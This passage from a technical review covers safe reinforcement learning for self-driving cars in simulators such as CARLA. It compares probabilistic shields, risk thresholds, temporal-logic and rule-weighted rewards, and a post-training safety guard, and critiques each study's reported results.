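Yang and colleagues' algorithm, probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG), combines two terms. The first term makes rewarding actions more likely under the shielded policy. On its own, it can still encourage dangerous actions, because at a report of 0.95 the car accelerates about one time in ten and is rewarded if nobody is hurt. The second term reduces a safety loss, −log P(safe), calculated for the shielded policy. In the example, this loss is 0.18 at a report of 0.3 and 0.52 at 0.95.

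The program calculates the safety of every action, so the network can learn that accelerating is dangerous without trying it. But the designer again has to weigh safety against reward, this time by choosing a coefficient, α, for the safety loss. In the experiments, setting α too high made the agents less safe and also reduced their reward.

### Stars, Pacman and Car Racing

The 2023 experiments used three games, not CARLA. In Stars, an agent collects stars on a grid while avoiding fires. Pacman is similar, but the fires move. In Car Racing, a car drives around an empty track and should stay off the grass. Each game had an easier and a harder version.

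Yang and colleagues compared PLPG with ordinary PPO and with VSRL, which uses a yes-or-no shield. They also tested ε-VSRL, which sometimes accepts an action at random without checking it. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps, and the results are averages of five runs. The table gives the violations that accumulated during training with noisy sensors, on a separate scale for each game. The last row is the plain average of the six scores.

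| Setting | PPO | VSRL | ε-VSRL | PLPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Stars 2 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

PLPG had the fewest violations overall, and its average return was slightly higher than the others'. In the first version of Car Racing, the yes-or-no shield did worse than no shield. Its sensors detect grass next to the car but not the car's momentum, so it may react too late to keep the car on the track.

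We can learn little about uncertain perception from these results, though, because the noisy sensors were more than 99% accurate and so can't have reported many values like 0.3. VSRL's average was 0.58 with perfect sensors and 0.55 with noisy ones, which doesn't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that rounding the sensor values harms safety. PLPG was also well ahead with perfect sensors, at 0.34, so its advantage seems to come mostly from the way it trains.

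### A risk threshold for valet parking

A shield can also use probabilities to decide whether to block a command outright. Cano Córdoba built such a shield for a self-driving car in a car park and tested it in Prescan, a commercial driving simulator. A policy trained by reinforcement learning follows a planned path, and the shield can override the policy's throttle and brake commands but not its steering.

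The shield relies on a model of how the car and each nearby pedestrian might move. The car's responses come from a detailed simulation of a real car. Each pedestrian's velocity is random, with a standard deviation in each direction of 2 metres per second for adults, 1 for elderly people and 3 for children. A child running at 4 metres per second, a case the worst-case model in the previous section left out, is therefore not unusual in this model. But each step is independent of the last, so the model underestimates how likely a child is to keep running in one direction.

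The shield accepts a command if:

```
P(avoid collision | command) ≥ λ · P(avoid collision | best command)
```

Both probabilities cover a fixed number of future steps and assume the best possible driving after the command. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.8 and the one-step numbers from the crosswalk, a report of 0.3 would rule out accelerating, and a report of 0.95 would allow only braking. This is much stricter than braking 22% of the time. However, the limit is relative to the best command, so if that command has only a 50% chance of avoiding a collision, the shield accepts any command with at least a 40% chance.

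Cano Córdoba compared the shield with an automatic emergency brake in 20 random arrangements of pedestrians, each lasting 20 seconds.

| Average | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to pedestrian (m) | 4.20 | 3.95 | 4.07 |
| Time with emergency brake active (%) | 19 | 8 | – |
| Use of brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Jerk (m/s³) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

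Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so lower values mean a smoother ride. The shield alone gave the smoothest ride, although jerk varied more between runs than between systems. The thesis doesn't report collision counts, so this result is better evidence of comfort than of safety. The shield assumes the pedestrian positions it receives are correct. Its probabilities cover where people might walk, but not the chance that the detector missed someone.

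A limit on the risk of each step doesn't cap the risk of a whole drive either. If λ is 0.99, each command can lower the chance of avoiding a collision to 99% of its previous value. After 20 such commands, that chance could be down to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both enforce a limit on total risk and permit every safe policy. Suppose a drive is equally likely to meet a cyclist or a pedestrian, and the specification allows crashes on at most half of all drives. A policy that hits only cyclists satisfies this, and so does one that hits only pedestrians. But a shield observes only the current drive, so if it permits both policies, it must also permit one that crashes every time.

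Heck and colleagues also built shields that do enforce the limit. One relies on worst-case assumptions about what the policy would do on other drives, but in tests it allowed no more than a classical shield. Another allows more, but it learns from recorded drives and may need a very large number of them.

### Shielding whole manoeuvres

A probabilistic logic shield works better when it looks further ahead, but the computation time rises quickly. In Pacman, Yang and colleagues reduced the violation score from 0.82 to 0.57 by checking three steps instead of one. This increased the time to evaluate the program from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds, and checking four steps took 27 seconds.

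*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia et al., 2026) presents a way to learn long-term safety instead of calculating it. The policy chooses between *options*, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. An option's safety is the expected product of its steps' safety probabilities. If these are 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, the option scores 0.2 from the start, whereas a one-step shield would not react until the fourth step.

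A second network, the *critic*, learns to estimate this number. After each step, the algorithm moves the critic's estimate toward:

```
P(safe | s, a) · [ β + (1 − β) · estimate for the next state ]
```

Here β is the probability that the option ends in the next state. The shield then uses Yang and colleagues' formula, with options in place of single actions.

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid, and named CARLA as a natural next step. Half of the episodes took place during school time, when pedestrians blocked the shortest route. On the smaller map, the car also repeated its previous move 30% of the time, as a crude form of inertia. On that map, the option shield had 75% fewer violations than a one-step shield when the critic learned alongside the policy, and 98% fewer when the critic was trained beforehand. The 75% is probably the fairer figure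 for safety during learning, since a pretrained critic depends on earlier driving. On the larger map, the car had few violations with the one-step shield, but it learned to reach the goal only with the option shield.

A real street would be harder in two ways. The agent follows an option until it ends, so this shield alone would not brake for someone who steps out partway through. Multiplying the safety probabilities of the steps can also count the same uncertainty many times. If the detector reports a 0.3 probability that the same shape is a person at each of ten steps while the car keeps its speed, the product is 0.85¹⁰, or 0.20. But there is a 70% chance that nobody is there, so the probability of safety is at least 0.7. The LogiCity tests avoid this problem because their sensors make no errors.

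### When the model itself is uncertain

The shields above treat the probabilities in their models as exact. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with a confidence interval, calculated by sampling every action in every state many times. If an outcome never occurs in 100 trials, for example, the 95% interval for its probability still extends up to 3.6%. The shield then plans for the worst probabilities in these intervals.

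It enforces the limit through a risk budget. Suppose the policy has a budget of 0.05, and an action leads to a busy street with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and otherwise to a quiet one. The policy must commit in advance to a maximum risk on each street. If it chooses 0.15 for the busy street and 0.02 for the quiet one, the worst-case risk is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.046, which is within the budget, so the shield allows the action. Committing in advance also avoids the problem with the cyclist and the pedestrian, because the shield receives the policy's plan for both outcomes.

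Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows stays within the limit, provided the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. They tested the method on media streaming, a grid world and Pacman, but not on driving. Their shields met the safety limit, while a shield that used plain estimates often failed to meet it when samples were scarce, even though it often earned high rewards. Each safety figure came from only 15 episodes per run, so the tests could have missed modest violations.

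The main drawback is the amount of data needed. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Sampling each action just 100 times in the two-car CARLA model from the previous section would require over 300 million samples.

### When the detector's probabilities are wrong

A detector is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. For example, 30% of the shapes it scores at 0.3 should be pedestrians. If it instead scores those same shapes at 0.05, the probabilistic logic shield raises the probability of braking only from 10% to 10.3%. The shield calculates a remaining risk of 2.8%, but the true risk is 17.0%, almost the same as with no shield.

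The same error can do more harm with a threshold shield. Suppose the shield blocks any action with a risk above 10%. A correct report of 0.3 would allow only braking, since keeping speed carries a 15% risk. A mistaken report of 0.05 would let the car accelerate at a true risk of 27%.

Wrong probabilities can make a shield harmful. If the detector overestimates the chance of a pedestrian ahead and underestimates the chance of a lorry close behind, the shield makes braking more likely when braking may be the more dangerous choice. The proof that the shielded policy is never less safe than the unshielded one doesn't rule this out, because it relies on the same probabilities.

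Training could also worsen the detector's calibration. The safety loss falls when the policy brakes for pedestrians or when the detector detects fewer of them, so an algorithm that adjusted both networks could train the detector to miss them. Yang and colleagues prevented this by training their detectors before freezing them.

A detector can be calibrated in one place and not in another, even if the detector itself doesn't change. Suppose it flags 90% of occupied crosswalks and 10% of empty ones. If one crosswalk in 100 is occupied, a flagged crosswalk has an 8% chance of being occupied. Outside a school, where one in five is occupied, the chance is 69%.

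Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid this problem by modelling the detector's error rates, such as the 90% and 10% above, which stay the same when only the mix of situations changes. They estimate an interval for each rate from labelled data. Their shield tracks all the beliefs about the true situation that fit the detector's reports so far, and allows an action only if it is likely enough to be safe under all of them. The shield improved safety in four test problems, one based on an aircraft taxiing by camera. But the version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and fog or a dirty lens could push the error rates outside their intervals.

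Evidence from CARLA is limited, partly because many of the studies that Delavari and colleagues reviewed take route information directly from the simulator. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) describes a test of an emergency braking system that uses YOLOv11, a common image-recognition network. The test used 181,000 images from 500 approaches to measure how often the network detected a stationary car in each 5-metre band of distance. Measuring detection by distance is more useful than a single accuracy figure because a late detection leaves less room to brake. But images from the same approach look alike, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated images would.

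Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, used PPO without a shield to train a car in CARLA to drive a 150-metre stretch behind slow traffic. They sometimes deleted vehicles from the car's view of the road, which made the car drive defensively. When they also gave the policy information about which vehicles were missing, the car generally finished sooner while still taking the risk into account. That information was always correct, so the result is a best case for what a calibrated detector could add.

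Calibration doesn't help with people the camera can't see. When the van hides Ben, the detector has no shape to score, and the shield leaves the policy unchanged. A programmer could add a rule that, for example, a van parked near a crosswalk hides a pedestrian with probability 0.02. This would be less restrictive than assuming someone is behind every van, but it would raise the example policy's chance of braking from 10% to only 10.1%.

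## What happens when rules shape the reward instead of blocking actions?

A rule in the reward leaves every action open to the car and changes which ones the policy learns to prefer. A shield needs correct facts when it acts, so it can't protect Ben while the van hides him. The reward has an advantage here because the car needs it only during training, when the simulator has Ben's position. The simulator can lower the reward when the car drives fast toward him while he is hidden, and the policy may learn to slow down near parked vans.

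The disadvantage is that the best policy can still break a rule when doing so earns more reward overall, because a rule that adds or subtracts points is only one term in the total reward. In the tractor example from the first section, the same kind of trade-off led the best policy to overtake at any crash risk below 18.75%.

### From a formula to a number

The simplest way to reward a rule in linear temporal logic is to subtract a point whenever the car breaks it. But the car then gets the same score for missing a safe distance by a centimetre as for missing it by 10 metres. Signal temporal logic gives a finer score, the robustness described earlier, which is positive when the car keeps the rule and negative when it breaks it. *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) defines it from single measurements upward. If a condition requires f ≥ c, its robustness is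 f − c. Longer formulas combine these numbers:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| not A | minus the robustness of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two |
| A or B | the larger of the two |
| always A | the smallest value over the period |
| at some point A | the largest value over the period |
| if A, then B | the larger of B's robustness and minus A's |

A rule might require a car to always keep at least 20 metres from the car in front and to reach 15 metres per second at some point. Suppose the gap at four moments is 26, 24, 21 and 25 metres, and the speed is 12, 14, 17 and 16 metres per second. The distance margins are 6, 4, 1 and 5, and the distance score is the smallest of these, 1, because the car must keep its distance at every moment. The speed margins are −3, −1, 2 and 1, and the speed score is the largest, 2, because the car only has to reach the target speed once. The drive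 must meet both requirements, so its overall score is the smaller of the two, 1. A positive score implies that the drive satisfied the rule, as *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) notes.

Early combinations of linear temporal logic and reinforcement learning relied on a model of the environment, according to *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025). Robustness could serve as a reward for tasks that end after a limited time. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, used it to train robots because robots can exploit hand-written rewards. A robot rewarded for cleaning up messes, for example, may learn to make them first. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, their policies learned faster and satisfied the specification by a wider margin than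 policies with hand-written rewards. The wider margin is less surprising than the faster learning, since only their policies were trained to increase that margin.

Robustness is awkward as a driving reward for two reasons. The score for "always" depends only on the worst moment, so gaps of 60, 60, 21 and 60 metres score the same as the gaps above. The final score is also unknown until the drive ends, so Li and colleagues awarded it once per trial. A car learning from this reward has to work out which of several hundred actions caused a bad score.

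Rules with "if" can also fail to reward safer driving. Suppose the rule is "if a pedestrian is within 10 metres, drive below 2 metres per second", and the car passes a pedestrian 9 metres away at 12 metres per second. The condition holds by 1 metre and the car is 10 metres per second too fast, so the robustness is the larger of −1 and −10, which is −1. If the car slows to 4 metres per second, the robustness is the larger of −1 and −2, which is still −1, so the car gains no reward for removing most of the danger.

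### Temporal logic in driving simulators

*Let Hybrid A\* Path Planner Obey Traffic Rules* (Li, Patel and Büskens, 2024) used the simpler reward of −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise to train a PPO policy that chose lane changes in ADTF, a software framework common in the car industry. One rule required the car to stay in the rightmost lane unless traffic was dense, and the other required a safe distance to the vehicle ahead during a lane change. The only other car drove at 1 kilometre per hour, and the ego vehicle drove at 2. The team also ran the system on model cars.

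The policy did best when it had to stick to each decision for 300 simulation steps, about the time a lane change takes. On a new map, the policies from all three training runs then followed the rightmost-lane rule in more than 85% of time steps. When the policy could issue a new command at every step, the worst run's figure was 78%. A separate path planner and an emergency stop prevented collisions, so the experiment tested obedience to the two rules, not safety. The reward depended only on those rules, so as the formulas are written, a car that stayed behind a slower one forever would have had a perfect score.

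Huang and colleagues used robustness as the reward on 100 traffic scenes from highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways. Their network estimates how much robustness the car can still collect from each position, and a conventional planner uses the estimates to choose a path. They trained the network on one rule at a time and had to add a reward for progress. Without it, the estimates fell as the car neared its destination, because fewer steps remained to collect reward.

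For the no-overtaking sign, the network started marking the left lane as bad about 70 metres before the sign, compared with 50 metres for a planner without learning. But the network's input included signs up to 100 metres away, while the other planner detected them only at 50 metres, so some of the gain may come from the longer range. The network's estimates were good for safe distance but erratic for passing on the right, which depends on the speeds of several other vehicles. Huang and colleagues support their comparison with training curves and maps of these estimates, not counts of violations, so it is hard to tell how much better the car followed the rules.

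A *reward machine* records what the car has already done. It is a diagram of stages with points attached to the moves between them, and the policy receives the current stage as an input. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026), formulas in signal temporal logic trigger these moves. In one test, which used the simple motorway simulator highway-env, the formulas detected when the car had spent ten steps following another too closely, driving slowly or staying out of the right lane. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues kept the formulas in the reward short because the robustness of a long one means little until the period is over, and used 100-step formulas only to judge the trained policies. Changing the penalty for leaving the right lane changed how often the car used that lane, as intended.

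The same method can stop a policy from settling for easy points, as the policies in CARLA did when they waited through green lights. In a pole-balancing task, a cart earned 2 points per step after reaching one target and 10 per step at a second. Some policies stayed near the first target and scored about 800 points. When a formula ended the trial for carts that stayed there too long, all ten training runs reached about 3,000 points.

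*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds linear temporal logic constraints to PPO and reports supporting experiments in CARLA. The fullest account of logical rules in a CARLA reward is in a study that uses first-order logic instead.

### Rules that set the weights for emergency braking

Asodia and colleagues do not award points for keeping a rule. They use rules to decide how much safety and speed should count at each moment of training. The reward for one image takes these steps:

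1. A network labels every pixel with a probability for each of 28 classes, such as pedestrian, vehicle and crosswalk.
2. Software groups the pixels of a class into objects. An object's confidence is the average probability of its pixels.
3. The positions of the objects supply more predicates. The left, middle and right thirds of the image give LeftOf, CenterOf and RightOf. The pixels below and beside a pedestrian show whether they are on the sidewalk, road or crosswalk. The car is "approaching" a crosswalk from 200 metres away and "at" it within 50.
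4. PyReason, a reasoning engine that allows degrees of truth, applies the rules. A rule's confidence is the average confidence of its conditions.
5. The rule confidences set the weights for safety and efficiency.

There are six rules:

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| efficiency1 | the road has no crosswalk and the lane is empty |
| efficiency2 | the car is approaching a clear crosswalk |
| efficiency3 | the car is at a clear crosswalk |
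| safe1 | a pedestrian is on the road directly ahead |
| safe2 | a pedestrian is on a crosswalk |
| safe3 | another vehicle hides a crosswalk |

Averaging the conditions makes a rule less sensitive to doubt than multiplying them would. If the network is only 30% sure that a shape is a pedestrian, and the other two conditions of safe2 have a confidence of 1, the rule's confidence is 0.77. This is cautious for a safety rule but incautious for an efficiency rule, since a crosswalk that is only 30% likely to be clear would still give efficiency2 a confidence of 0.83. PyReason also attaches an interval of 5% either side to each confidence, but this has almost no effect because the reward uses the midpoint.

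The reward is then:

```
w_safety     = (β1·safe1 + β2·safe2 + β3·safe3) / 3
w_efficiency = (α1·efficiency1 + α2·efficiency2 + α3·efficiency3) / 3

reward = w_safety · g_safety + w_efficiency · g_efficiency + g_smooth
```

The α and β values set the importance of each rule. The g terms are the same as in the first section. The safety term, g_safety, is −ζv²/d with a further penalty for a collision, where v is the speed and d is the distance to the pedestrian. The efficiency term, g_efficiency, is λv, and the smoothness term, g_smooth, penalises abrupt changes of speed.

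Suppose α, β, ζ and λ are all 1, every active rule has a confidence of 0.9, and the pedestrian is 20 metres away. The last column ignores smoothness and future rewards.

| Scene | Active rules | Safety weight | Efficiency weight | Best speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road without a crosswalk | efficiency1 | 0 | 0.3 | as fast as possible |
| Van hides the crosswalk, nobody in view | efficiency3, safe3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 m/s |
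| Pedestrian on the crosswalk ahead | safe1, safe2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row depends on what "clear" means. Asodia and colleagues define IsClear in a table as free of occlusions, but they write in the text that the software asserts it when the crosswalk contains no pedestrians. Their example drive fits the second meaning, because confidence in efficiency2 and safe3 rises together as the car nears a crosswalk hidden by other vehicles. Under that meaning, the system would treat the crosswalk as clear while Ben is behind the van, and only safe3 would favor caution.

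Another weakness of the formula is that the safety weight multiplies the collision penalty, which is part of g_safety. If the vision software misses a pedestrian and no safety rule applies, the agent receives no penalty for hitting that pedestrian. A designer could avoid this by leaving the collision penalty outside the weighted term.

### The symbolic scene vector

The policy receives a vector of 2,048 numbers that mixes symbols with ordinary image features. It never receives the rules or their weights. Each symbol, such as "pedestrian", "crosswalk" or "below", is a fixed random vector of the same length. Two random vectors this long are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular, so the symbols remain distinguishable when the system combines them.

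One operation binds symbols into a statement, such as "crosswalk below pedestrian", and produces a vector unlike any of its parts. Addition combines several statements into one vector. For every road user, the system binds its class, its neighbours and its location on a 16-by-16 grid. It adds features from the same part of the image, then sums over all road users. Trucks get a weight of 0.75 and cars 0.5, because trucks hide more of the road.

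### Results with and without the subtler rules

Asodia and colleagues tested each trained policy on 100 drives per setting, with 10 pedestrians at low density and 50 at high density. At high density, 40% of the pedestrians ran and 40% crossed unexpectedly, although the running speed was only 6 kilometres per hour, a brisk walk. The first number in each cell is for a partly hidden pedestrian and the second is for a fully hidden one. Drives that neither succeeded nor crashed ran out of time.

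| System | Success, low (%) | Collisions, low (%) | Success, high (%) | Collisions, high (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99 / 99 | 1 / 1 | 97 / 95 | 3 / 5 |
| Image features without symbols | 98 / 96 | 2 / 4 | 86 / 88 | 14 / 12 |
| Symbols without image features | 87 / 87 | 13 / 13 | 70 / 67 | 30 / 33 |
| Earlier reward based on risk factors | 98 / 97 | 2 / 3 | 91 / 89 | 9 / 11 |
| Without safe2 and safe3 | 9 / 11 | 91 / 89 | 2 / 3 | 98 / 97 |
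| Without efficiency2 and efficiency3 | 73 / 91 | 8 / 2 | 91 / 79 | 6 / 4 |
| Without all four | 94 / 91 | 6 / 9 | 79 / 88 | 21 / 12 |

On quiet roads, the full system was barely better than the version without symbols or the one with the earlier reward. In dense traffic, it had less than half as many collisions as either, though with 100 drives the size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. Multiplying symbols and image features instead of adding them gave similar collision rates, but the car stopped 5 to 6 metres away rather than 3 to 4.

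The earlier reward came from the same research group and also adapts to the scene. Asodia and colleagues criticise rewards with fixed weights but did not include one in the comparison. Their results therefore support these rules over one other adaptive reward, but do not show whether a carefully tuned fixed reward would have done as well.

Without the rules safe2 and safe3, the car hit someone on 89% to 98% of drives across all three traffic densities, and it stopped about a metre away on average. When the researchers also removed efficiency2 and efficiency3, collisions fell back to between 6% and 21%, which suggests that the missing safety rules alone did not cause the high collision rate.

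The balance between the two sets of rules likely explains this. With all the efficiency rules but only safe1, the car earns points for speed at a crosswalk with nobody in view, and speed isn't penalized until a pedestrian is directly ahead, when it is often too late. With only efficiency1 and safe1, the car has little reason to speed up near an apparently empty crosswalk, because efficiency1 applies only on roads without a crosswalk and safe1 applies only when a pedestrian is directly ahead. An engineer who adds a sensible efficiency rule without the matching caution rule could therefore make the car far more dangerous.

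Removing only efficiency2 and efficiency3 made the car drive too cautiously. It stopped about 6 metres away and ran out of time on up to 27% of drives. That figure may be too high, because the published percentages for success, collisions and timeouts in that setting add up to 110%.

Confidence in efficiency3 also jumped up and down as pedestrians stepped on and off a busy crosswalk, and the weights changed with it. In the example drive, the car briefly pulled away while people were still crossing. The reward is used only during training, so no rule could have held the car back during the drive.

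### The Highway Code as a reward

A newer study from the same group gives points for obeying the law directly. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained a vision-language-action model, a network that takes an image and text and outputs driving commands as well as an explanation. It has about two billion parameters. The model first learned to imitate a rule-based driver from about 20,000 CARLA images. Reinforcement learning then adjusted it with three checks based on The Highway Code:

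- **Safe speed (Rule 125).** The road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility each set a maximum speed. The lowest of the four applies.
- **Following distance (Rule 126).** Traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle type each give a factor, and the largest one multiplies a base stopping distance. If the base is 20 metres, a factor of 2 for rain and 1.5 for fog give 40 metres. Fog adds nothing once it is raining.
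- **Road-user priority (Rules H1 and H2).** The car must start to slow down for people at certain crossings, or for pedestrians who are crossing or waiting to cross a road it is turning into. The check asks only whether the car begins to slow, so a car that brakes too gently and hits someone could pass.

A second vision-language model, whose weights stay fixed, processes each image and fills in true-or-false predicates, such as whether the road is wet or a pedestrian is waiting to cross. PyReason uses these predicates to determine which checks apply.

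The checks depend on an action's outcome, but the car can't try the action because training uses recorded images. Dagda and colleagues instead calculate the outcome with a *bicycle model*, which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel and predicts its position and speed a moment later. The model ignores tyre slip, and the predicates for the scene stay the same whatever the car does.

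Each applicable check scores +1 if the car passes and −1 if it fails. The reward is the average score, plus 0.05 times the share of checks passed, minus the squared difference between the car's action and the recorded driver's. If two checks apply, the reward before the squared difference is subtracted is 0.025 when the car passes one and 1.05 when it passes both.

This reward still weighs giving way against matching the recorded action, and the balance changes with the scene. Passing the priority check instead of failing it adds 2.05 points when it is the only check that applies, but only a third of that, or 0.68, when all three apply. If the recorded driver kept the throttle fully open and the car has to release it completely to pass the check, the difference from the recorded action subtracts 1 point. Giving way then raises the total reward when only the priority check applies, but lowers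 it when all three do.

The learning algorithms compare actions in groups. For each image, the system samples four actions close to the model's own choice and scores them all. If the scores are 1.05, 1.05, 0.025 and −1, the mean is 0.28, and subtracting it gives advantages of 0.77, 0.77, −0.26 and −1.28. Training makes the first two actions more likely and the other two less likely, with the same kind of clipping as PPO. This version is called Dr. GRPO. Ordinary GRPO also divides the advantages by the spread of the scores, and GDPO does so separately for the rules and the imitation penalty. GRPO and GDPO also penalise the model for moving far from what it learned by imitation.

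The table gives each check's average score on the images where it applied. Scores range from −1 (the model always failed) to 1 (it always passed).

| Check | Imitation only | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Road-user priority | −1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The overall pass rate rose from 92.9% to 97.6% with Dr. GRPO, and to 97.3% and 97.4% with the other two. These three results are not clearly different, given the variation between training runs. A high average can hide a serious failure, since the model that scored 92.9% never slowed down for a pedestrian when the check required it.

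Following distance improved least. Dagda and colleagues suggest this is because it depends on long interactions with other vehicles, but the test may also contribute. If the recorded car is already too close, one action can hardly change that. Braking at 5 metres per second squared for half a second widens the gap by only about 60 centimetres compared with keeping speed.

The imitation model complied with the speed check on 43.6% of images with icy roads, and reinforcement learning raised this to 100%. The increase is a good example of what rules can add, because the recorded driver apparently did not slow down enough for ice. However, the researchers report collecting data in clear and rainy weather, so the vision model may have mistaken some wet roads for icy ones.

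Dagda and colleagues also retrained the model with one check removed from the reward at a time. Priority violations rose from 0% to 6.1% without the priority check, which they take as evidence that the model learns a separate behaviour from each check. But priority violations also rose to 5.4% without the speed check and to 4.4% without the distance check, even though the priority check was still in the reward. The checks seem to depend on one another more than they conclude.

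The largest reservation is that the team tested the model offline, on about 3,600 held-out images, with the same rule checker that had supplied the reward. If the vision model misses a pedestrian, the checker finds nothing wrong in either training or testing, so "zero violations" means only that the checker found none. Because the test was offline, the model's decisions also never affected what it saw next. After training with Dr. GRPO, it braked on 38.7% of straight stretches, compared with about 30% for the other two methods, and accelerated on only 4%. A model that braked on every image would pass most of these checks, and only the imitation penalty discourages this. Dagda and colleagues plan closed-loop tests in CARLA, which would show whether the car still makes progress.

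### Logic in supervised training and in perception

Some neuro-symbolic drivers in CARLA use neither reinforcement learning nor traffic rules. A *logic tensor network* turns logical formulas into a loss function, so training makes the formulas as true as possible. In *Dynamic Path Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Elrasas, Ehab and colleagues trained two such networks, one for throttle and brake and one for steering, on recordings of CARLA's automatic controllers.

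Elrasas and colleagues use only one formula: for every example, the network's output equals the recorded command. This is ordinary imitation with an unusual measure of error. With 500 examples, the throttle and brake network's error was 55.6% lower than that of a comparison network with a standard loss, but with 20,000 examples the difference was negligible. The method could in principle include formulas about giving way or keeping a distance, but they leave these to future work. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether logic makes driving safer.

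Rules can also train the object detector that supplies the car's facts about its surroundings. Training normally penalizes all detection mistakes equally, although missing a car in the next street matters less than missing one straight ahead. In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) had a detector and a hand-written speed controller drive together in CARLA. Four rules then scored each drive for collisions, insufficient distance, unnecessary braking and lack of progress. When a wrong detection led to a violation, training pushed the detector toward the correct answer, more strongly for worse violations.

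The table gives the total violation score on a new map, where lower is better. The detectors had trained only in clear weather.

| Reward for the detector | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 105.6 | 479.3 |
| Rules only | 76.5 | 129.4 |
| Both | 102.3 | 164.0 |

In clear weather, the detector trained on rules correctly identified 84% of the objects relevant to the rules, compared with 54% for the one trained on accuracy. It was less accurate on other objects, at 58% compared with 66%. This trade is sensible if the rules cover everything that matters, but these rules covered only objects ahead in the car's own lane. Ann, who is still on the sidewalk, would not count until she stepped into the road.

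Training a detector for safety could teach it to miss pedestrians, as the previous section explained. Fan and colleagues avoid this because their rules use the true positions from the simulator, so missing a pedestrian makes the score worse. The method needs this privileged state during training, but the finished detector does not.

### A preference is not a prohibition

A reward built from a perfect rule can still favour a policy that breaks the rule. Suppose one policy always keeps 1 metre more than the safe distance, so its robustness, the margin by which it satisfies the rule, is always 1. Another keeps 6 metres extra on nine drives out of ten and falls 5 metres short on the tenth. Its average robustness is 4.9, so training for the highest average favours this second policy. Training for the highest probability of keeping the rule would favour the first. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues cite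 earlier work that treats these as two separate goals. Even with the second goal, training returns the best policy it finds, which may still break the rule sometimes.

Zhang and colleagues' intersection experiment, described in the section on shields, tested the same safety checker both ways. Collisions became more common when the checker was used as a penalty in the reward, but none occurred when it could override the car's actions. Asodia and colleagues' best policy still collided on 1% to 5% of drives. That rate is good for a policy that drives past hidden pedestrians using a single camera, but far too high for a real crosswalk.

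Larger penalties only partly solve the problem, because a car penalised heavily enough for violations will stop making progress, as the one without efficiency2 and efficiency3 often did. Rewards seem best suited to rules that are a matter of degree, such as keeping to the right lane, leaving a generous gap or slowing down near a parked van. A rule that a car must never break requires a check on the action itself. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues similarly want a shield that strictly forbids their motorway agent from accelerating when another car is dangerously close.

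## Can rules correct a driver that has already been trained?

Engineers can also add a check on the car's actions after training. In August 2026, Patiño Idarraga and colleagues fitted TransFuser v6 (TFv6), a driver that uses cameras, lidar and radar, with the safety guard described in the first section.

In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) trained TFv6 to imitate a rule-based driver with access to privileged state, instead of having it learn by trial and error. They made that driver ignore road users outside TFv6's camera view, because a network can't learn much from examples of braking for someone it can't see.

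The guard's results are therefore only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning drivers. The guard doesn't depend on how a network was trained, but it needs a planned path and a list of detected objects. *PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that most reinforcement learning drivers in CARLA output throttle and steering directly. It also describes DriveAdapter, which added emergency-brake rules to the reinforcement learning driver Roach and significantly improved its performance. This is more direct evidence, though for a much simpler set of rules.

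### What the guard reads and changes

TFv6's command consists of a steering value and a pedal value, which runs from −1 for full brake to 1 for full throttle. The guard checks this command against four things TFv6 already computes or receives: the objects it has detected, a labelled overhead map of the scene, radar distances and speeds, and its planned waypoints. The guard uses five rules to turn this information into limits.

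| Rule | When it applies | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | a solid obstacle is on the planned path | pedals |
| Speed limit | the car exceeds an urban speed ceiling | pedals |
| Red light | the car is running out of room to stop | pedals |
| Pedestrian | someone is in the crossing area ahead or about to enter it | pedals |
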